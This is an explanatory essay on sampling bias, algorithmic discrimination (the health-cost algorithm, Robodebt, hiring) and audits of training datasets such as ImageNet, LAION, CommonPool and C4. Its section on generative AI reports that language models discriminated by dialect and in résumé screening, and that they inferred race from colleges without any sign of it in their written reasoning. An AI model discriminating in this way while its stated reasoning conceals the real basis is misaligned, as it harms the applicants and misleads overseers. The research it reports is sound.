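Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey also got the trend wrong, since its estimates rose faster than the CDC's count. The results from Yang and colleagues show how both sides can be partly right. For week-to-week changes, the American survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113, compared with 15 for the overall rate. Its typical error in the weekly change was only 0.7 percentage points. But those errors were mostly in the same direction and added up to roughly ten points over 14 weeks, so the survey was a poor measure of the change since winter. Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that one effective sample size cannot describe both the overall rate and its changes, although their defence of trends holds only over short periods.

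### What carries over to machine learning

Meng's formula applies directly to a model's accuracy on a test set, because accuracy is an average. Suppose a speech recogniser is right 95% of the time for four fifths of the population and 75% of the time for the rest. Its true accuracy is 91%. If the second group supplies only 5% of the test recordings, the measured accuracy will be 94%. A test set a thousand times larger from the same source would give 94% again, with a smaller margin of error.

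Meng's argument does not apply directly to training, because his paper covers population averages and leaves predictions about individuals to a sequel. A model that predicts whether someone has had a vaccine, and knows that person's education, can still be accurate if its training data has too many graduates. It can learn a separate pattern for people without degrees, as long as the data includes enough of them and they resemble the ones who are missing. The second condition is harder to meet. The Household Pulse survey adjusted for education and race and still had a large error, which suggests that respondents differed from non-respondents even within the same groups, unless false answers explain the error.

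The formula also does not mean that messy data are useless for prediction. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) points out that flexible models have achieved some of the best results on tabular data despite many errors and little or no manual cleaning. One of its examples is a hospital model built from uncleaned records of day-to-day operations. A model can sometimes make up for a wrong entry in a patient's record by using the patient's other entries, but it has no entries for people who never came to the hospital.

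Researchers could find the bias in vaccination surveys by comparing them with an official count. No such count exists for how everyone speaks or writes, so developers cannot calculate ρ for web text, and researchers who audit datasets have to look for missing groups in other ways.

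## The case that data-driven systems discriminate and concentrate power

A model can treat some groups worse than others even when its training data includes everyone and records them accurately. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how this happens even when nobody intends it. Other critics argue more broadly that collecting data on a large scale gives companies and governments too much power over the people in the records.

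### Five ways a model can discriminate

Barocas, an information scientist, and Selbst, a lawyer, focused mainly on hiring. An employer who wants a model to pick out promising applicants first has to choose a target, the measurable outcome the model will predict. "Good employee" is too vague, so the employer might use how long people stay in the job. If members of one group tend to leave sooner, the model will recommend fewer of them, even if they do the work just as well. A model that predicted productivity might recommend different people.

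Training data can also be biased, either in the labels or in the sample. St George's Hospital Medical School in London once sorted applicants with a program that imitated its past admissions decisions. Those decisions, which served as the labels, had put women and ethnic minorities at a disadvantage, and so did the program. Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in Boston residents' phones to find potholes, had a biased sample. Fewer reports came from neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones, so a city that relied on the app would have repaired fewer roads there.

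The choice of features (the facts about each person that the model may use) can also cause harm. An employer might give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university because it is easy to look up. Capable people from some groups are less likely to have attended a famous university, and a model without more detailed information can underrate them.

Some features are useful predictors but also proxies, or stand-ins, for a trait such as race. Suppose that people who live near their workplace stay in the job longer. In a segregated city, an applicant's distance from work is also a good indicator of race. Deleting race from the data does little good if other features still reveal it. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, warn that if developers also remove the obvious proxies, the model will rely on less obvious ones.

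Finally, an employer can use any of these mechanisms on purpose, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. Someone who does not want to hire from a certain group could train a model on decisions they know are prejudiced, then present its recommendations as neutral.

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex) from disparate impact (using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without a good business reason). Most of the five mechanisms involve no intent, so a victim would usually have to show disparate impact. The employer can then reply that the model predicts job performance. Barocas and Selbst thought this defence would often succeed, because developers build models to do that. They concluded that reform would require "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness.'"

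Proxies make reform harder. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, admits that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track race to be a concern, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a related conflict for employers, who cannot consider race if they want to avoid disparate treatment but have to consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the model learns from them.

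The article had more effect on computer science than on the law. Researchers founded the field of algorithmic fairness partly in response to it, according to a 2020 essay by Kusner and Loftus included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. US enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications for many employers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

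### A health score that predicted costs

Barocas and Selbst described how data-driven systems could discriminate. The best-known measurement of such discrimination comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year.

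Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. Scores above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for extra help, and scores above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

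Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, that Black patients have less trust in the health system, and that some doctors treat Black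 patients differently. The study could not separate these causes.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. However, the patients selected using the illness target accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected using the cost target. An insurer that mainly wants to find expensive patients would prefer the cost target, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a program partly meant to save money.

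News reports usually gave a larger number than 26.7%. According to Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*, fixing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. Because the simulation used illness counts from the year the algorithm was trying to predict, and never replaced a White patient with a sicker White one, the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a real model can do.

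Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people they enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of being overpaid welfare. Australia bases each fortnight's benefits on what the person earned in that fortnight. The government compared the incomes people had reported with annual earnings from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's actual income.

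Deanna Amato's case became the test of the scheme in court, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) includes the whole calculation. Amato earned $24,811 from a café in the tax year from July 2011 to June 2012. She worked full time in the first half of that year, then cut back to study and received Austudy, a student benefit. The department calculated her fortnightly income as:

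$24,811 ÷ 366 days × 14 days = $949.05

It then replaced the amounts she had reported between 21 March and 26 June with $949.05 a fortnight. On that income she would have qualified for much less Austudy, so it concluded she owed $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. The alleged debt was larger than the $2,882.20 she had received for the period, because the calculation also included two weeks of payments she never got.

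The letters went to an address Amato had left in 2014. She first heard of the debt in January 2019, months after the government had taken her $1,709.87 tax refund. When the department finally asked her employer and bank for records, it found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by a total of $486.64 in two others.

Unstable incomes like Amato's were normal among the people the scheme targeted. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the later inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of people with earnings on Austudy or the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. For young people on Youth Allowance, the figure was less than 3%.

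A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times reprinted the overview of its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Before Robodebt, the department had compared the same two sets of records for years, but staff checked each case and asked employers for details, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts calculated by averaging.

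The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives a slightly lower figure of $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts for the same reason, and the department corrected those cases while continuing to average other people's income. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averages could not prove a debt. The commission's 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions, according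 to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

Robodebt's consequences have continued into 2026. In March, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution. In June, a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier $112 million settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, while the 2015 proposal had estimated gross savings of $1.1 billion. The new payments are due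 before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Robodebt automated a simple averaging calculation and did not use machine learning. It matters to critics of big data because it joined two large datasets and treated the result as knowledge about individuals. In Amato's case, the problem was how officials used the tax office's figure, not the figure itself. They estimated fortnightly income from an annual total, much as the health algorithm estimated illness from costs. Automation then made the mistake easy to repeat. But much of the blame belongs to people who ignored legal advice, and a more sophisticated program would not have stopped them.

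### Comparing algorithms with people

One objection is that the people algorithms replace are biased too. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago for a 2004 study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Résumés with typically White names received about 50% more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names. Evidence that a model discriminates therefore does not show that people would discriminate less.

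Sendhil Mullainathan also worked on the health study, and compared the two in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People". Nobody can retrain thousands of hiring managers by changing one variable, but the health algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Mic quotes Ziad Obermeyer as saying that the bias was fixable "not with new data" but by changing the target. Choosing a target also forces people to state what they want, which Barocas values because it opens their goals to debate.

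Newer tools make such checks easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same kind of health data. With data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify which of three targets produced the least bias.

The ability to inspect algorithms is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human judgment is always fairer, but inspection requires access. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as rare, because companies usually keep widely used algorithms secret. People who received Robodebt notices got no explanation of the calculation, which made it hard to challenge even though it was simple division. Inspection also doesn't settle which definition of fairness to use, and some definitions conflict, as in predictions of reoffending.

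### Arguments about power

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil linked discrimination to secrecy and scale. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2014 post on her blog mathbabe, she agreed with Barocas and Selbst that existing law was not equipped for the problem. Her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes scoring systems that are opaque, affect large numbers of people and seriously harm them. One example is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who lost her job in 2011. Her principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her, but a formula based on test results gave her a low score. Wysocki suspected that her pupils' previous school had inflated their earlier results, which would have made their progress under her look poor.

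The same evaluation system also had benefits. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) found that test results rose when poorly rated teachers left and others replaced them. Wysocki still needed a way to contest her own score. But O'Neil's argument relies heavily on individual cases, and a few unjust dismissals can't show that a system does more harm than good overall.

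Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is about companies that profit from watching people. In Zuboff's account, Google first kept records of searches to improve its search engine. Around 2001 it began using the records it did not need for that purpose, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", to predict which advertisements people would click. Companies that sell predictions have a reason to collect more of this surplus, and then to steer people's behaviour so that the predictions come true.

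Companies' data collection and advertising revenue are well documented, but how far the companies can steer people is less clear. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested messages on Facebook during the 2010 US elections. People who saw the faces of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The effect on any one person was tiny, but the researchers estimated that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), objects that Zuboff believes too much of what the companies tell advertisers about their powers of persuasion, and he thinks their power comes mainly from monopoly. The disagreement matters in practice because breaking up a company would reduce a monopoly but might leave several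 smaller firms collecting the same data.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that colonial powers took land and labour while describing them as free for the taking, and that companies now treat the details of people's lives the same way. They call this data colonialism. They do not claim that it is as violent as historical colonialism, but they think it could provide the basis for a new economic order, as colonial wealth did for industrial capitalism.

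No experiment can test whether "colonialism" is the right word, but the comparison explains why critics object to data collection itself, even when nobody can point to a wrong decision that resulted. It describes what people lose less well. People whose land is taken can no longer farm it, but people still have their posts after a company copies them. They also get useful services in return, although Couldry and Mejias doubt that they have much real choice.

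Data justice gives people something more specific to demand. Linnet Taylor's *What Is Data Justice?* (2017) defines it as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through their data. This includes being counted when it helps, staying private when it doesn't, sharing in the benefits of data, being free to avoid a technology, and being able to challenge discrimination. Removing bias from a model is therefore only part of what is needed. Robodebt would be unjust under this definition even if its errors had fallen equally on every group, because the people accused were highly visible to the government but could not see how it had reached its figures.

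### Generative AI

Recent critics have applied the argument about power to generative AI (models that produce text or images). In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its competitors to colonial empires. She describes how they take writers' and artists' work as training material, and how Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter out such material. The pay is documented, but the comparison to empires is an interpretation, as it was for Couldry and Mejias.

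Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies exaggerate what AI can do to attract investment and justify replacing workers with something worse. Their low opinion of the models' abilities has become hard to defend. Their concern about who benefits does not depend on that opinion, since a company that owns a very capable model may have more power than one that owns a poor one. Models that anyone can download weaken the claim that a few companies control the technology, though training a leading model still takes more money than most organisations have.

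Studies of language models have found discrimination in different directions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), models were given statements in African American English and in standard American English. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to recommend convicting them of a crime. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models screening résumés with realistic details about the company and the job favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

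The history of discrimination alone is not enough to predict which group a model will favour. Some of Barocas and Selbst's mechanisms still apply, since the models in the résumé study also inferred race from candidates' colleges. There was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which outsiders can do only if the developer releases the weights.

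## What audits of machine learning datasets found, and what repairs achieved

Bias in a model can come from its training data or from its developers' choices, and the model's behaviour alone may not reveal which. Some researchers therefore audit the dataset itself, systematically examining what it contains, where it came from and whom it may harm.

Most of the well-known audits date from 2019 to 2023. Dataset makers have since changed or withdrawn most of the audited datasets, so the findings mostly describe the data as it was then. The audits cover only data that outsiders could obtain. The largest developers' private collections have had much less outside scrutiny and could be better or worse.

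### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. There is good reason for a database of English words to include insults, but less reason to use them as labels for photographs of real people. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed every category that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many insults were not marked. The full dataset ended up with 2,832 categories of people. Few researchers paid attention to them, because the annual ImageNet competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

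*Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) drew wide attention to ImageNet's person categories. Kate Crawford, who had co-written the 2012 critique of big data, and the artist Trevor Paglen found a picture of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure" and one of a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob". Other categories were racial slurs. Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload photographs of themselves and see the labels it gave them.

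Crawford and Paglen picked striking examples of bad labels and did not estimate how common they were. But their main objection would apply even if such labels were rare. Nobody can see from a photograph whether someone is a "debtor", and a dataset that pairs the word with faces trains a model to guess it from appearance. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

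In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the 1,000 competition categories, which had seemed harmless. They ran face detectors and a pornography detector over the images, then checked suspicious categories by hand. The face detectors found between 101,070 and 132,201 people, depending on the detector, none of whom had agreed to be in the dataset. The hand check confirmed 62 images that they classed as misogynistic, including photographs taken up women's skirts. They could easily identify some of the women with a reverse image search, so even this tiny share of more than a million pictures could do serious harm.

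The ImageNet team's repair focused on the person categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend when misapplied, such as a religion. Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word brought a picture to mind. The team recommended dropping every category with an average rating below 4.

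| Categories of people | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

In their survey, Paullada and colleagues describe the removal of ImageNet categories as a response to Crawford and Paglen. But Yang and colleagues say they started the project in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, months before ImageNet Roulette became famous. ImageNet (2021) announced that the full dataset was available again without the removed categories.

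In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could go. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that 25,593 images from the deleted categories were still in the new version, because many pictures had more than one label. The category "rapper" remained and contained only Black men. "Friend" and "stranger" also remained, although both labels depend on who is looking at the picture.

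Some of these categories remained because workers rated them easy to picture. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because workers with daughters could easily picture one. Yang and colleagues admit that a high score does not mean anyone can tell from a photograph that a woman is somebody's daughter. The repair removed most of the insulting labels but kept the practice of labelling strangers by how they look.

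A separate repair dealt with privacy in the competition subset. The ImageNet team found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the images, and released a version with the faces blurred. Models trained on the blurred version recognised objects almost as well. Blurring gives people no say in whether their pictures are used, but the result shows that a privacy measure can reduce accuracy only slightly when the task does not require faces.

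### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

*80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, also used WordNet, taking 75,062 of its nouns as labels for 79,302,017 pictures from the web, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Unlike ImageNet, it relied on automatic collection alone, so whatever a search engine returned for a noun became an example of it.

Prabhu and Birhane counted the pictures under a selection of offensive nouns in 80 Million Tiny Images. Nearly 2,000 were labelled with the same racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The creators withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020, soon after journalists asked about the findings. They apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

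Prabhu and Birhane had recommended only deleting the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team was doing. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said they went further because there were too many pictures to inspect, and the pictures were so small that people often could not tell what they showed. Deleting the slurs would have been simple, but it would have left any offensive pictures that had innocent labels.

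Other datasets had the same vocabulary. Prabhu and Birhane found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had rejected. The Tencent dataset was also built on WordNet, so repairing ImageNet did not fix it.

### Hateful captions in LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of image links and captions from Common Crawl. It released LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs, in 2021 and LAION-5B, with more than 5 billion, in 2022. LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold. It warned that the datasets were uncurated and advised against using them in finished products, but Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B.

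Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found pictures and captions depicting rape, along with pornography and racist slurs, in LAION-400M soon after its release. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether such faults become rarer as datasets grow. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. They ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en through a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at a particular group.

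The program rated 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger as more likely than not to be at least one of these. Birhane and colleagues report this as a 12% increase, comparing the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger's. The central figures give an increase of 15%, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. The difference is too consistent to be chance. At these rates, the full datasets would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million such captions, mostly because the second dataset is much larger.

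The result is strong evidence against the idea that more data dilutes hateful content, but it does not show that size itself makes a dataset worse. A random tenth of a dataset contains about the same share of hateful captions as the whole. The share rises when curators accept worse material to collect more, and LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible cause, and say LAION may also have drawn on poorer parts of Common Crawl.

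Their measure also depends on one program's hate scores. The program gave 0.902 out of 1 to a political headline against spending on illegal immigrants, which only some readers would call hateful. Nobody had tested how well it handled different varieties of English. LAION's safety filter checked only the images. Among the pairs that passed it, 0.24% still had captions the program rated as probably hateful, so a curator would need to filter the text as well.

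In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested what models had learned from the two datasets by giving them photographs of faces and a choice of labels that included "criminal". Among the larger models, those trained on the larger dataset were 65% more likely to choose that label for Black men and 69% more likely for Latino men. Among the smaller models, those trained on the larger dataset were 20% less likely to choose it for Black men and 47% less likely for Latino men. The effect of more data therefore depended on the model, and these results do not fit a general law that bias grows with scale.

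### From biased data to biased models

A newer audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), measured how closely bias in the data matches bias in the models. It analysed nearly the whole dataset. A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people, and the researchers kept the 199,931,986 that were large enough to judge. The researchers then trained two classifiers to label each person's apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity, using examples on which three other models had agreed.

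These labels record appearance rather than identity, and the racial ones are uncertain. On 648 images, agreement was only moderate to good, both between the classifier and human annotators (0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement) and among the annotators themselves (0.654). The classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity for more than half the boxes.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. In images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was three times as high as in the dataset overall, the share who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked White was 22% lower. A caption can contain a crime word because the person is a victim, a lawyer or an actor, so these figures do not show how often captions call someone a criminal. A model that learns which words and faces go together may still pick up the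 association.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with the models using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that clearly showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women, and how often Stable Diffusion drew a woman when asked for a picture of one. In a linear fit, the share of women in the images accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias from word to word.

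This is the best evidence so far that such models take much of their gender bias directly from their training data, but it is still a correlation, because the team did not train a model on rebalanced data to see whether the bias went away. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions were paired with pictures of people who were not White. Balancing the pictures might not fix the remaining 30% to 40%, which could come from less direct patterns in the data or from the training process.

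### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The most serious finding about LAION came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied internet abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not look through the pictures himself. He started with links that LAION's own filter rated very likely unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for images similar to the matches. Child protection organisations, which may lawfully view such material, checked the results.

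Thiel identified 3,226 suspected abuse images, about one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The count is probably too low, because many links had stopped working and fingerprints match only images that someone has already reported. Thiel cautioned that an image generator that has learned about children and about sexual activity may be able to combine the two without having seen any abuse images, though he thought the images probably had some influence.

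LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023, saying it had zero tolerance for illegal content. Before the datasets returned, Human Rights Watch checked a tiny fraction of the data and found links to ordinary family and school photographs of children, 170 from Brazil and 190 from Australia, some with names and locations. LAION agreed to remove them.

In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION checked the dataset's links and image fingerprints against lists from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada and removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that Stanford's partners had confirmed. One of the two versions also leaves out most other sexual content. The removals repaired a problem that was well defined because trusted organisations already kept lists of illegal images, but no comparable list exists of people who object to having their photographs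 in a dataset.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

In 2023, academic and industry researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs also drawn from Common Crawl. They tried to prevent some of the earlier problems by filtering out sexual images and automatically blurring faces.

Rachel Hong and colleagues audited about 0.1% of the CommonPool dataset in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They found thousands of images containing personal information, including passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs and cover letters, that they could match to real people through LinkedIn and other searches. Some listed a person's disabilities, the results of a background check, or the birth dates of their children.

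Hong and colleagues estimated that the blurring had missed about 102 million faces in the full dataset. They extrapolated that number from a small sample, but even a good detector will miss many faces among billions of pictures. The pictures came from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. Many people therefore posted theirs before image generators were widely known, and could hardly have agreed to help train one.

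Someone who posts a CV online for employers to read can normally take it down after finding a job, even though a defender of scraping could say that they had made it public. Taking it down breaks a dataset's link to it but does not change the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Stochastic parrots and the filtering of web text

In the best-known criticism of text datasets, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued, without conducting an audit, that even a huge amount of web text does not represent a wide range of people. OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that Reddit users had posted. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys estimated that between 9% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. People who face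 harassment online also tend to leave, which makes the remaining text less varied.

The paper adds that a model trained on old text may repeat views that society has since abandoned. It recommends collecting only as much data as developers can afford to document. It also objects to large models' energy use and calls the models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. That description has aged badly, as have similar claims in Bender's later book *The AI Con*.

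Google, where Gebru and some of her co-authors worked, asked them to withdraw the paper or remove their names from it. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean was right that the paper says little about ways to reduce bias, but one common method of cleaning web text turned out to have the kind of effect the paper warned about.

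In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a dataset that Google researchers had made from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive to train a language model called T5. To remove pornography and abuse, the Google researchers had deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400 "bad" words. Google had published the code but not the finished dataset, so Dodge and colleagues ran the code with and without the list to see exactly what it removed.

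They sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be deleted. Of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither sexual nor offensive, and for "lesbian" the figure was 22%. Most of those pages were what the filter was meant to catch, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing by and about gay people.

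The list affected dialects even more unevenly. It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2% of pages in English associated with White speakers. African American English made up 0.07% of what was left. These figures come from a program that estimates dialect from word choice. It was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer pages, but errors of that kind can't easily explain a difference of nearly seven to one.

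C4 was large for its time, with 156 billion tokens, but its word-list filter removed much of the dialect text gathered at that scale. Dodge and colleagues advised developers against using word lists in this way, and some followed that advice. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi rejected C4's word rule for its 2023 dataset, RefinedWeb, because the rule could block medical and legal pages, and screened web addresses instead.

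Removing the word list solves only part of the problem, because developers also use classifiers to select "high-quality" text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Image filters can have similar effects. In a 2024 study of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found that selecting image-text pairs by their CLIP scores excluded data about LGBTQ people and older women at higher rates. Developers who filter harmful content therefore need to audit what the filter discards as well as what it keeps.

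### What happens to withdrawn datasets

After a dataset is withdrawn, people can keep using and sharing the copies they have. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied how often this happens in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), analysing nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. Two of the datasets had been withdrawn in 2019. One was MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. The other was DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance footage of students at Duke University, and its makers had broken the terms of their ethics approval.

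Researchers went on using both datasets after they were withdrawn, in what Peng and colleagues estimated to be hundreds of papers. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M were still available on file-sharing sites. Researchers had also cropped, relabelled or cleaned the originals to make new datasets, which had their own names and download pages and remained available. The withdrawal notices did not help. According to Crawford and Paglen, Microsoft said only that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to delete a copy.

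Developers also kept using uncleaned versions of ImageNet after a cleaned version was released. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models trained on large versions of ImageNet in a popular online library. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models had appeared since its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the ImageNet website no longer offered, and 38 used versions that Google or Microsoft had made from it.

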